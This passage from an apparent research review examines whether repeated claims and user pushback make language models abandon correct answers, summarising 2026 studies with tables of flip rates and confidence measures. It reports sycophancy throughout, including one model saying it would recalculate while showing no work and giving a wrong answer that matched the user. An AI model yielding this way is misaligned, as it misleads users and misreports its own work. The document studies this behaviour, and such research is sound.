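
A more basic problem with the ratio is that Xu and colleagues ended a conversation as soon as the model gave a wrong answer. The model had no chance to correct itself, so the total number of wrong answers could never fall. Each further turn also gave the model another chance to make a random error.

Suppose a model pays no attention to the user at all but has a 1% chance of slipping each time someone asks the question. After one check, 1% of its answers are wrong. After four checks, the share is

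1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

This gives a ratio of 3.9, so a message with no effect would score almost twice as high as the best result for ChatGPT or GPT-4.

Measuring how much of the growth comes from slips would require a matched control, in which the model goes through four turns of neutral conversation with the same checks. Xu and colleagues use the word "control" for the bare false claim, not for a conversation without it. Their results hint that slips happened. They had chosen only questions that GPT-4 answered correctly, but when they asked again before the persuasion began, it got about 9% of the questions behind the table wrong or answered "don't know". They attribute this to a slightly higher temperature setting.

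Those questions dropped out before the user said anything, so the rate of slips among the rest was presumably lower. But even a 0.6% chance of slipping at each of the last three checks would be enough to take GPT-4's error rate from 1.8% to 3.6%. ChatGPT changed its answers much more often. Leaving aside "don't know" answers, about 22% of the answers that hadn't changed when the user first named a wrong answer changed over the next three turns, or roughly 8% per turn. Some of that is probably a real effect of the user's persistence, but it is far below the 27% that changed at the first turn.

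Xu and colleagues also extended the conversation with ChatGPT on yes-or-no questions, so that the user repeated the false claim over ten turns. They compared this with a single prompt that told the model to learn a false sentence, pasted the sentence five or ten times and then asked the question. ChatGPT gave the false answer much more often after the pasted copies than after the conversation, even when the user had made the claim ten times.

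The order to learn the sentence may account for much of this. But there is another difference. In the previous section's rough arithmetic for copying, the share of attention that goes to 100 approaches 1 as the copies pile up. In an argument, the model usually restates its own answer between the user's objections. By the time it replies to the *n*th objection, the transcript contains *n* statements of each number, and the share for 100 is

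n / (n + n) = 1/2

If a user repeats an objection and the model repeats its answer each time, the objection makes up half of the repeated statements, however long the argument lasts. The split is less exact in real conversations, because a model often repeats the user's claim in order to reject it, but the model still repeats its own position as often as the user does.

### Three pushes in 2026

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from eight developers in September 2026, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The 200 questions included simple facts, logic puzzles, disputed policies and personal choices. After the model answered, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times. If the question had a right answer, the user pushed a wrong one.

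The three pushes were worded differently. In the first, the user said they were "pretty sure" of the answer and asked whether the model was sure too. In the second, the user said they kept coming back to that answer, and in the third, they asked the model to say plainly that the answer was right. The plain version used only these messages. In 12 other versions, each push began with an extra sentence that contained a fallacy, such as a claim that everyone else agreed, or expressed an emotion, such as hopelessness.

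The models adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with the fallacies and 13.2% with the emotions. These figures exclude conversations where the model's first answer already agreed with the user. Every version included the repeated pushes, so the comparison shows that adding a bad argument to repetition did not raise the rate on average, not that repetition works better than a bad argument. But claiming that everyone else agreed raised the rate to 17.4%, while telling the model that it must either agree or not care about helping lowered it to 9.1%.

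The timing is more revealing. Across all 13 versions, 84.0% of the adoptions that lasted to the end of the conversation began at the first push. The second push accounted for another 9.3%, and the third for 6.6%. If those shares also hold for plain repetition, 1,000 conversations with 150 adoptions would go like this:

| Push | Conversations still holding out | Adoptions | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
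| First | 1,000 | 126 | 12.6% |
| Second | 874 | 14 | 1.6% |
| Third | 860 | 10 | 1.2% |

If every push had been as effective as the first, the total would have been 332 rather than 150. The chance that a push would work fell even though the user became more direct each time. The chance of a change caused by pushing could be lower still, because the model might have changed some answers if the user had just asked again, and Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

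Counting only the wrong answers that a model kept until the end greatly lowers the rate for some models. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, gave the user's wrong answer at some point in 59.8% of conversations about the harder logic puzzles, but ended with it in only 12.5%. Xu and colleagues' rule of stopping at the first wrong answer would have produced the 59.8% figure. Other models rarely changed back. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, withdrew fewer than 4% of its concessions in most versions of the test.

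When the models withdrew a concession on a question with a right answer, they returned to that answer only 23% of the time. Otherwise, they gave a third answer or stopped committing to any. A user who keeps objecting can therefore unsettle a model's answer without getting the model to settle on the one the user wants.

### Weak repetition or easily moved conversations

A fall from 12.6% to 1.6% could mean that a second push is much weaker than a first, or that every push is equally strong but the conversations differ.

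If the model has an 84% chance of giving in to each push in 150 of the 1,000 conversations, and no chance in the other 850, it gives in to the first push in 126 conversations. The second push works in 84% of the remaining 24, which is about 20, and the third works in about 3. Across all the conversations where the model hasn't yet given in, the chance that it will do so at the next push falls from 12.6% to 2.3% and then to 0.4%. The chance falls because fewer of the remaining conversations are ones where the model can be moved, although in those it is still 84% at each push.

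In Yang and colleagues' conversations, how often the models adopted the user's answer varied with the type of question. They did so 1.3% of the time on simple facts, such as the capital of France, 29.7% on the harder logic puzzles, and 77.0% on personal choices between two reasonable options, such as whether to wind down with a warm bath or a slow walk. A user who asks that question and then says they favour the bath has given the model a good reason to recommend it.

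Such choices made up an eighth of the questions but produced more than half of the lasting adoptions (about 1,310 of 2,453), nearly all at the first push. The published figures imply that, without these choices, about two thirds of adoptions came at the first push, rather than 84%. The chance of adoption would be about 4.6% at the first push and 1.1% at each of the next two. Mixing choices about baths and walks with questions of fact therefore explains part of the steep fall, but with those choices excluded the chance still drops to about a quarter of its first value.

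Models also gave in at very different rates across the remaining questions. For the harder puzzles, Yang and colleagues used a model's first answers in the other 12 versions to judge whether it could usually solve a puzzle. Models gave in during 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could usually solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they usually couldn't. When a model's first answer was right, but apparently by luck, it gave in 38.6% of the time, about as often as when its first answer was wrong.

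With reasoning at its maximum, Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Luna solved nearly all of these puzzles and never adopted the user's answer. The outcome of these conversations seems to depend largely on whether the model can check the user's claim, which is settled before the user repeats it.

There are also reasons to think a second push really is weaker. When the witness repeated that the bridge has six arches, that was some evidence of confidence, but less than the first statement provided. A model that had learned from human text to give repetition less weight would sensibly respond less to each repetition. A model that has just defended its answer might also be more likely to defend it again, since it is continuing a transcript in which it has already done so.

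One could separate the two explanations by running each question many times. If the first push changes 30% of answers to a question, a second push of equal strength should change about 30% of the remaining answers. If it changes only 5%, the push has lost strength, because the question and the model are the same throughout. Random differences between runs could still mean that the remaining answers are harder to change, but that would be a smaller problem than pooling different kinds of questions.

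Repeating an objection can make a model less confident in an answer without changing the answer, and a study that counts only changed answers will miss this effect. Xu and colleagues estimated confidence from the probability that Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, gave to its "yes" or "no". Among the answers that never changed, confidence was generally lower after one turn. After four turns, more answers had either low or high confidence. Continued pressure apparently lowered confidence in some answers and raised it in others, and an average could easily hide both changes.

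### When later turns bring new arguments

Some studies do find that the pressure accumulates, but in those the user keeps saying something new. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Belief Systems?*, rebuilt Xu and colleagues' procedure and applied it to five models, with yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. As before, each conversation began with the bare false claim. In the repetition version the user then made the same claim three more times, and in the other three versions the user moved on to evidence, credentials or emotion. The researchers published the number of answers that changed at each turn for all four versions together, which gives these chances of a change among the answers still standing:

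| Model | First turn (%) | Second turn (%) | Third turn (%) | Fourth turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 75.4 | 56.5 | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 55.5 | 56.8 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 46.5 | 31.3 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.8 | 30.1 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 5.2 |

The second turn had far more effect here than the second push did in Yang and colleagues' test. It was about as effective as the first turn in Llama 3.3-70B and Mistral 7B, and more than twice as effective in GPT-4o-mini, probably because the arguments begin in the second turn. The third and fourth turns added more passages of the same kind, and the chance of a change fell sharply in all five models. A first argument after a bare claim may have much more effect than a third argument in the same style.

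Testing that explanation requires separate figures for pure repetition, which these counts do not give. As before, the falling chance of a change at the third and fourth turns could also be because the easily changed answers had already changed. Huang and colleagues write that the smaller models made over 80% of their changes at the first turn, but by these counts only the smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, did. The share for Mistral 7B was 53%.

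The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5 in these conversations. When GPT-4o-mini changed its answer at the fourth turn, its average confidence had already fallen from 4.34 before the argument to 4.19, 4.06 and then 3.90. When it never changed its answer, its confidence fell only from 4.56 to 4.50. So at least some late changes followed a gradual decline in confidence.

This is the best evidence in these studies that earlier turns can weaken an answer before a later one changes it, but it is far from conclusive. The researchers sorted the conversations by how they ended, which tends to make the ones that ended badly look worse along the way. Most of the declines presumably happened while the user was presenting arguments. Asking for a confidence score also made some models more likely to change their answers and others less likely.

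*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) reports a longer test, in which changes of position kept accumulating over ten rounds. One copy of the model Qwen3 235B defended an assigned position, for example that biofuels are a sustainable way to cut carbon emissions, and another copy wrote a rebuttal of 150 to 200 words in each round. The defender had the whole conversation in its context and was instructed to keep its position or reconsider it in light of the counterargument. After each round, a third model judged whether the defender had switched sides.

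In the researchers' statistical model, the log odds of a switch rose by 0.50 per round, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. If, for illustration, the defender had switched sides in 1% of debates on some topic after the first round, the figure after the tenth would be about 48%. The chance of a new switch would also grow as the debate went on, whereas the reverse happened in Yang and colleagues' conversations. Some of that growth, though, comes from the shape of the fitted curve.

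This debate might build up pressure when bare repetition does not, for several reasons. The challenger wrote a new rebuttal each time, so by the tenth round the context contained at least 1,500 words against the defender's position. The defender had explicit permission to change its position. It was also defending a side the researchers had assigned it, and giving up an assigned side is rather different from abandoning an answer about the number of arches on a bridge. The challenger did not simply repeat its first rebuttal in any version.

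The experiment does show that what the user says can affect switching when the number of rounds stays the same. When the challenger drew on invented personal experience that matched a character description, the odds of a switch were about 2.4 times as high as with ordinary rebuttals. Giving the defender the same kind of character description, without changing what the challenger said, did not reliably increase switching.

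Kelley and Riedl found the same pattern in a second set of conversations, in which users' immediate wishes conflicted with a long-term goal, such as wanting extreme workouts while trying to avoid injury. With each round, the model became more likely to side with the immediate wish, and rebuttals that included personal experience again had a larger effect. Some of this change may have been reasonable, because a user's account of their own life can be relevant information here as well as pressure.

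Bouleimen and colleagues cite a large shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs, but that shift also followed ten rounds of discussion, so it is weak evidence about the effect of just saying "100 arches" ten times.

To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers could copy a conversation just after the model rejects the first objection and continue each copy differently. In one copy, the user would neutrally ask for the answer again. In the others, the user would repeat the objection word for word, reword it or offer a new argument. The neutral copy would be the control, and the difference between the model's responses in that copy and in the word-for-word copy would measure the effect of stating the objection a second time. Researchers could repeat the procedure after the third and tenth objections.

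## Which part of a user's message changes the answer

A user who says "No, it has 100 arches" rejects the model's answer and puts a number into the context. Most experiments on pushback combine the two, so a changed answer could be a response to either. Several studies from 2026 separate them. The distinction matters for repetition because a second "No, it has 100 arches" rejects the answer again but adds no new number to the context.

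### Saying "wrong" and naming an answer

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a set of 200 trivia questions. The model got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued the same conversations with different second messages and counted how many answers changed.

| The user's second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers broken (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
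| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says "wrong" and names the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Names a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says "wrong" and names a plausible wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Asking again and agreeing did almost nothing. Naming the right answer repaired 70% of the errors without any objection, and naming a wrong one broke 65% of the right answers. (Most of the 15 right answers that seem to break when the user objects and names the right answer are mistakes by the automatic scoring.)

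Tran concludes that the model responds to the answer a user names, not to the user's stance. That holds when the model corrects a wrong answer, but it is too strong when the model starts with a right one. Simply telling the model that its answer was wrong turned 71 right answers into wrong ones, nearly as many as naming a wrong answer did. It prompted the model to change its answer without suggesting a replacement, so few of the new answers were correct.

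Surprisingly, a wrong answer from the user broke fewer of the model's answers when the user also said that the model was wrong (30, compared with 77 when the user didn't). An explicit objection may lead the model to compare the two answers, but the messages also differed in wording, so we can't tell from the table whether this explains the difference.

The request to answer again included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong, which could explain why so little changed. But the model corrected only four errors when the request was just "Again, briefly".

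Asking the question a second time corrected none of the 81 wrong answers. Repeating it through the fifth turn corrected two, and repeating it through the tenth corrected three. Naming the right answer at the third turn corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the phrasing. When given the option to abstain, the model did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had been answering correctly.

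Asking the same question again in a fresh chat corrected none of the wrong answers. This is not very surprising, because Tran had the model always pick its most likely next token, so the same question should nearly always get the same answer.

Starting a new conversation can help when the user caused the error. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied 46 conversations in which a user had talked Llama-3.2-3B out of an answer it had given correctly in two different wordings. The model got 16 right when asked again with the whole conversation in its context, and 41 right when asked in a fresh context. Its weights could still produce those answers, whereas Tran's model had presumably never been able to give the right ones.

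Tran repeated the test of stubborn errors on four models, setting the predictions and scoring in advance. Every message that didn't name an answer corrected fewer than 15% of the errors, while plainly naming the right answer corrected 72% to 92%. The 72% was for Mistral-7B, and it falls to 55% excluding replies that mentioned the user's answer only to reject it.

All of these results come from models with 3 to 32 billion weights that gave short answers to questions in English. Asking again may correct more errors when a model can redo the work. On grade-school mathematics, "Try again" corrected 10% of the remaining errors, while naming the right answer corrected 44%.

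### A named answer without a speaker

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found much the same when they checked SycEval, an existing test of sycophancy. In SycEval's mildest objection, made after the model has answered, the user says the model is wrong without offering an alternative. When Gupta and colleagues changed this objection only by adding a named answer, the share of replies that followed the user rose by 14 to 49 percentage points across three small models and two kinds of question. The addition made little difference to SycEval's strongest objections, which already name an answer.

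An answer named in the message can change a model's answer even when it is attributed to no one. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed six small open-weight models their own first answer, followed by six lines that each stated the same wrong answer, such as "The answer is B." The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. Labelling the lines as the words of six people lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%.

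Some of that 66.5% probably comes from the clutter of the inserted lines. Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully, made the models drop 19.7% of their right answers. Even six lines that stated the right answer made them drop 25.7%. When the lines named an option that did not exist, the models dropped 15.2%, so they needed a real alternative to switch to.

### Four measures of confidence that disagree

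A model could also become more or less sure of an answer without changing it. Tran measured confidence in four ways on the same conversations:

- *Stated confidence* is the number the model gives when the prompt asks how sure it is.
- *Likelihood* is the average probability the model assigns to each token of its answer, given the tokens before it.
- A *probe* is a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Tran trained it to tell right first answers from wrong ones and then left it unchanged for later turns.
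- *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "true" when the prompt asks whether its own answer is true or false.

For likelihood, the average is a geometric one. If an answer has T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

L = exp[(1/T) Σ log pₜ]

All four measures run from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each changed, on average, between Qwen2.5-7B's first and second answers.

| The user's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
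|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees with the model | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Says "wrong" and names a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Says "wrong" and names the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user asked again without giving evidence for or against the answer, the model's stated confidence fell, the likelihood it assigned to its answer rose, and P(True) hardly changed. The likelihood probably rose because the first answer was already in the context, and models assign higher likelihood to repeated text.

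*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models operating software tools were about 28 times more likely to repeat a command that had failed twice in the transcript than one that had failed once. After three failures, the factor was about 56. Telling the models not to repeat the command did not help.

Likelihood can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to decide which answers to trust. Before the user spoke, a randomly chosen right answer from Qwen2.5-7B had a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen wrong one about 85% of the time. After the user had objected and named a wrong answer, this fell to 63%, while P(True) still picked out the right answer about 86% of the time.

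P(True) fell by 0.85 on average when the model had just switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The model seems to have given the user's answer while rating it false.

The probe's output rose by 0.38 when the model kept a wrong answer after a repeated question, and it also rose when the model switched to the right answer. Tran interprets the probe as tracking whichever answer the model is keeping, rather than the truth. When Tran tested the probe on questions outside its training set, this pattern held in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not in four other models. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed the exact pattern in the table, although the measures disagreed in other models too.

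### An opinion and a dispute

Huang and Zhang tested much stronger models, eleven from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in about 760,000 replayed conversations. In their test, SycoLens, they ask a model whether the narrator of a short story acted wrongly or acceptably, then replay its answer and add one line from the user. They measure the line's effect as the share of answers the model changes after seeing it, minus the share it changes in the matched control. This correction can be large, since Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers in the control on some long arithmetic problems.

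Some lines gave an opinion and named the opposite verdict, and others disputed the model's answer without naming a verdict. The table shows the effect of one line of each kind, in percentage points.

| Model | "I'm fairly confident this was [the opposite]" | "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
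| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5-mini moved most under the opinion and very little under the dispute, while Haiku 4.5 moved most under the dispute. Across ten of the models, the average correlation between the ranking by an opinion and the ranking by a dispute was −0.01, so how easily an opinion moves a model barely predicts how easily a dispute does. Different opinions ranked the models similarly (0.82), as did different disputes (0.88). When the models had to answer yes or no instead of replying freely, the rankings by opinion and by dispute were more alike, with a correlation of 0.34 to 0.65 depending on the analysis.

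These stories have only two possible verdicts, so a user who rejects one has in effect named the other. The models still responded differently, so something other than missing information must explain the gap, perhaps the confidence the user expresses or how developers trained each model to handle complaints.

Calling the answer or the model stupid moved the models by only 2 to 3 points on average, as did asking "Are you sure?" Stating an opinion moved them by 12 to 13 points.

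### When the model was unsure to begin with

Huang and Zhang also asked each model about each story 21 times before the user said anything. If p is the share of answers on one side, they measured how evenly the answers split with

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

The measure of disagreement is 0 when all 21 answers agree and close to 1 when they split almost evenly. A 17–4 split gives about 0.38, just above the 0.35 cutoff for divided answers. The fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories with divided answers than on stories where all 21 answers agreed. For the dispute, the difference was about 37 points.

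The opinion moved Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten stories where it was most divided and 17.5 points on those where it had always given the same verdict. There were so many more stories of the second kind that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

Yielding is more reasonable when a model is uncertain, since a model that answers "eight" only 12 times out of 21 has little reason to defend that answer. But uncertainty doesn't explain the 17.5 points. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) also reports that almost all the models it tested yielded more often as their uncertainty rose, but still yielded some of the time when they were certain.

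### Recalculation and surrender

Moral stories have no verifiably correct answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. In these, a program repeatedly adds one number to another or subtracts it according to fixed rules, and the task is to determine whether the result after many rounds is above or below a threshold. This let them check whether a flip was to the correct answer and whether the reply contained any visible working.

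Sonnet 4.6 mostly recalculated when the user objected. It showed numerical work in 15% of replies without an objection, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil objections. About nine in ten of the replies that showed work under those four objections ended on the correct side. When the user said they were fairly confident of the opposite answer, replies with numerical work accounted for 29.7 points of the effect and replies without it for 2.2.

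Under the same line, Haiku 4.5 mostly switched to agree with the user, as it did in 98% of its replies that showed no working. It changed right answers more readily than wrong ones. In one published example, it wrote that it would recalculate "more carefully", but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong result that agreed with the user.

Objecting to Sonnet 4.6's answer had largely the same effect as asking it to check, but less so when the user sounded more confident. When the user claimed to be certain, only 43% of its replies showed any working.

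### When the user brings an argument

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tried to separate the effect of arguments from that of social pressure. They had models write arguments of one, three, five or ten sentences for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They then started a new conversation with a model that had answered correctly and gave it one of these arguments, describing it only as reasoning that supported another choice.

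The seven models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their right answers. The average flip rate was 21% in elementary mathematics and 81% in moral disputes. Models flipped more often when their first answer contained more hedging, which fits the other evidence on uncertainty.

The length of an argument hardly mattered on average. One-sentence arguments flipped 48.4% of answers and ten-sentence arguments flipped 50.2%, although the two smallest Qwen models flipped about 10 percentage points more often with the longer ones. Every argument also supported a particular option, and Hu and Qu's result suggests that naming an option could cause many of these flips on its own. Testing this would require a condition that names the option without giving any reasoning.

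*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) compared the effects of a bare note naming a wrong option and a false argument on Qwen3.5-27B, using questions the model answered correctly only some of the time. When its earlier answer was not in the context, the model changed 27.6% of its right answers to wrong ones after the note and 40.2% after the argument. When its earlier reasoning and answer were in the context, it changed 1.9% after the note and 20.5% after the argument. The argument therefore added more to the effect when the earlier reasoning and answer were present (18.6 percentage points) than when the earlier answer was absent (12.6 points).

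Including the model's earlier reasoning also made wrong answers harder to correct. A bare note naming the right option corrected 80% of wrong answers without that reasoning, but only 23% with it. The reasoning protected right answers about as well when it was attributed to another participant, so the protection does not seem to depend on the model treating the answer as its own.

### What a second assertion adds

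When the user says "100" again after rejecting "eight", the second message adds another copy of the number to the context and another sign of displeasure, but no reason to believe that 100 is correct. Only some of these experiments repeated anything, and most did not repeat the user's claim across several turns.

| Work | What it repeated |
|---|---|
| Tran | The question, over as many as ten turns |
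| Huang and Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, Nikeghbal and colleagues | Nothing: the user objected once |
| Ni | The model's earlier answer, but not the claim against it |
| Hu and Qu | The named answer, up to six times in one message |
| Dutta and colleagues | The named answer, over four turns of growing pressure |

Repeating the named answer can have some effect, but only up to a limit. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* for an idealised model that reads a question followed by repeated copies of the same assertion. As the number of copies grows, the model's internal state approaches a fixed point that depends on the question. On some questions enough copies will change the answer, but on others the fixed point falls short of where the answer changes, so no number of copies would be enough. By contrast, enough independent witnesses could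 overcome any initial odds short of certainty. The proof covers a single prompt in which the model never replies.

In a real argument the model replies, so its defence of "eight" is in the context too. Ni's result suggests that this makes a bare "100" much less persuasive the second time, particularly if the model has explained its answer. But the protection is far from complete, since Tran's model had its own short answers in its context and still gave up most of the right ones when the user named a wrong answer.

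The extra displeasure probably matters less, because the insults had little effect. A second objection could still lead a model like Sonnet 4.6 to recalculate, which would help if its first attempt contained a slip. It might only give a model like Haiku 4.5 another chance to give in to the user.

Dutta and colleagues came closest to testing a repeated claim. Their user gave the same false answer in four turns, first contradicting the model, then asserting the answer confidently, then insisting and finally appealing to authority. They compared this with putting all four messages in the last turn, to see whether spreading out the pressure mattered.

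Qwen3.5-4B adopted the false answer 27 points more often when the pressure came turn by turn. Llama-3.2-3B showed a smaller difference that could be chance, and a DeepSeek model showed none. But the user's words grew stronger with each turn, and in this comparison the researchers filled the model's side of the conversation with fixed acknowledgements, so the model could not defend its answer. Qwen's result may therefore be weak evidence of what happens when a user keeps repeating "100" and the model keeps answering "eight".

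## How the effects in models compare with the illusory truth effect

The argument that language models show the illusory truth effect runs like this:

1. Repeating a claim makes a model more likely to accept it.
2. The repetition adds no evidence for the claim.
3. The repetition works through ease of processing, or through something that plays the same part in a model.
4. So the effect is of the same kind as the one in people.

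There is good evidence that some kinds of repetition make some models more likely to accept a claim. It is less clear than it looks whether the repetition adds evidence, and nobody has shown that it works through anything like ease of processing. Naphade calls the extra influence of paraphrased documents an illusory truth effect but also suggests that models confuse repetition with consensus. If so, they misjudge how many sources agree, which a model could do without anything like a feeling of ease.

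### Acceptance without evidence

Repeated exposure raised truth ratings in GPT-3, Gemma and Qwen, but not in GPT-5-nano. Repeated passages have the largest effects, mainly when they compete with another claim. Ross and colleagues found that neither copies nor paraphrases of a document significantly improved models' answers when nothing competed with the right answer. The evidence for a repetition effect is weakest for repeated assertion, because most models that give in do so at the user's first objection, before the user has repeated anything.

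A claim might deserve more trust when several newspapers print it than when only one does, even if the experimenter made the copies, because the model has only the text to go on. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, separated the number of copies from the number of outlets. They gave four models news reports making 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The models had no way to check the claims, and they accepted true claims about invented people about as often. The table shows the percentage of false claims they accepted.

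| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they reprint one wire story | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

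Llama's acceptance was no higher after three copies from one outlet than after a single report, so its jump to 71% depended on the additional outlets. Those outlets could have been real evidence if they had checked the story. Repetition from one outlet raised phi4's acceptance from 21% to 62%, so the repetition itself mattered for that model.

A second objection can also be weak evidence, like a witness's insistence, so a model could be responding sensibly if it then becomes slightly less sure of "eight arches".

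### The human signatures in models

The table compares the effects in models with the six signatures of the human effect. "Matched" means that at least one experiment found the human pattern.

| Human signature | Repeated exposure | Repeated passage | Repeated assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, graded change | Matched, though larger in Gemma and Qwen | Contradicted: some shifts are very large | Untested: most studies count changed answers |
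| Specific to truth | Matched in GPT-3, contradicted in Qwen, doubtful in Gemma | Untested | Untested |
| Each repetition adds less | Untested | Matched for trivia, contradicted where more copies reduce acceptance | Matched, but without a control for chance changes |
| Lasts beyond the session | Contradicted: the effect needs the earlier text | Contradicted for the same reason | Contradicted: most answers recover in a new chat |
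| Weaker with a focus on accuracy | Untested: GPT-3 could copy its earlier truth rating | Matched in GPT-4o, barely in Llama-2-13B | Untested |
| Needs nobody to insist | Matched | Matched | Untested: the user always insists |

Repeated exposure comes closest to the human effect, but no single model shows the whole pattern. The difference in size is most obvious for repeated passages. Repetition multiplies the odds that people answer "true" by about 1.9, while going from one report to three copies from different outlets multiplied those odds by more than 30 in both Llama 3.2 and phi4.

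Adding more copies then lowered acceptance. Llama's acceptance fell from 71% with three copies to 44% with ten, and phi4's from 90% to 50%. Some of phi4's fall may come from replies that ran past the length limit, which Metales and colleagues counted as not accepting the claim. In the human trivia experiments, truth ratings levelled off after many repetitions but did not fall like this.

The effect could last if the repetition were in the training data. Metales and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Churina and colleagues, who trained Qwen 2.5 models further on text containing false claims. The models changed far more of their answers as the share of false claims grew. A change made by training is closer to a lasting human memory than anything in a prompt, but changing the share of false claims is not quite the same as repeating one claim while everything else stays fixed.

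### Three explanations and what they predict

One explanation for why repetition sways models is that it makes a claim's words more likely, and the model accepts likelier claims more readily. This would be the nearest equivalent of processing fluency in people. Another is that the model treats a copy of a claim as additional independent evidence. A third is that the model learned to defer to users when developers trained it on human feedback. Each explanation could be right for a different kind of repetition.

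| Comparison | Raised likelihood | Poor counting | Learned deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words or a paraphrase | Same words have more effect | A paraphrase has at least as much effect, because it looks more like a separate report | Little difference |
| Third party or user | Little difference for the same text | More apparent sources have more effect | The user has more effect |
| Neutral rating or challenge | Both show the effect | Both show the effect | Mostly the challenge |
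| New chat without the earlier text | No effect | No effect | No effect from the old conversation, but the model defers to the next user |

We can learn little about which explanation is right by starting a new chat, because under all three, removing the text removes the effect. It would be more useful to paste the old argument into a new chat as a conversation between two strangers and ask the model which of them is right. The repeated objections should then matter less if the model had been deferring to its user, but they should still matter if it counts badly or responds to likelihood.

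### Wording, speakers and challenges

The effect of wording differs between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more claims after three differently worded reports than after three identical ones, which fits poor counting better than raised likelihood. Llama 3.2 did the reverse. Raised likelihood may be part of the reason, but it can't easily explain the result alone, because three copies from one outlet repeated the claim just as often and had no such effect on Llama.

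Telling Gemini Pro that the reports reprinted one wire story reduced its acceptance from 76% to zero. Listing each report's original source, with no instruction on how to use the list, reduced acceptance to 1%. The model could evidently use information about where the copies came from. But it overcorrected, because three copies of one report should be about as convincing as the single report, which it accepted 64% of the time. Perhaps the note made the story look suspicious as well as showing that it had only one source.

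Deference to the user cannot be the main reason that models accept what they read. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave nine models wrong answers to arithmetic problems, either as a tool's output or in a user's message. All nine models adopted the wrong answers more often when they came from the tool. When they came from the user, "my calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is", by a median of about 18 percentage points. Hu and Qu's finding that wrong answers swayed models even without a speaker supports the same conclusion.

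Deference may matter more when the user challenges an answer the model has already given, as when ChatGPT agreed with a user but still rejected the claim in a hidden check. But a model can also accept an answer it judges false without being challenged. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic puzzles that required setting several variables to true or false without breaking any rule. When asked to check proposed solutions, the models correctly rejected many that broke a rule. When given the same solutions as possible answers to the puzzle, the models used 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected. A gap between what a model accepts and what it judges true therefore doesn't show that it is trying to please someone.

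A more direct test of learned deference would compare a base model with the chat model trained from it. Both would see the same repeated claim in two settings, a neutral document and a user's objection. If preference training causes the effect, repetition should sway the chat model more than the base model, mainly when the claim is in the objection.

### When models count copies correctly

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built problems with an exact answer, so that a model's count of the evidence could be checked against the correct one. In each problem, two sources each issue three reports on whether something is true or false, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt explains how strongly the errors in one source's reports are correlated, using a number δ. At δ = 0 the errors are independent, and at δ = 1 the source's three reports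 are effectively copies.

Three agreeing reports from one source are then worth between one and three independent reports. The weights that best described Claude Haiku 5.5's answers were too high throughout:

| δ | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Weight in Haiku 5.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
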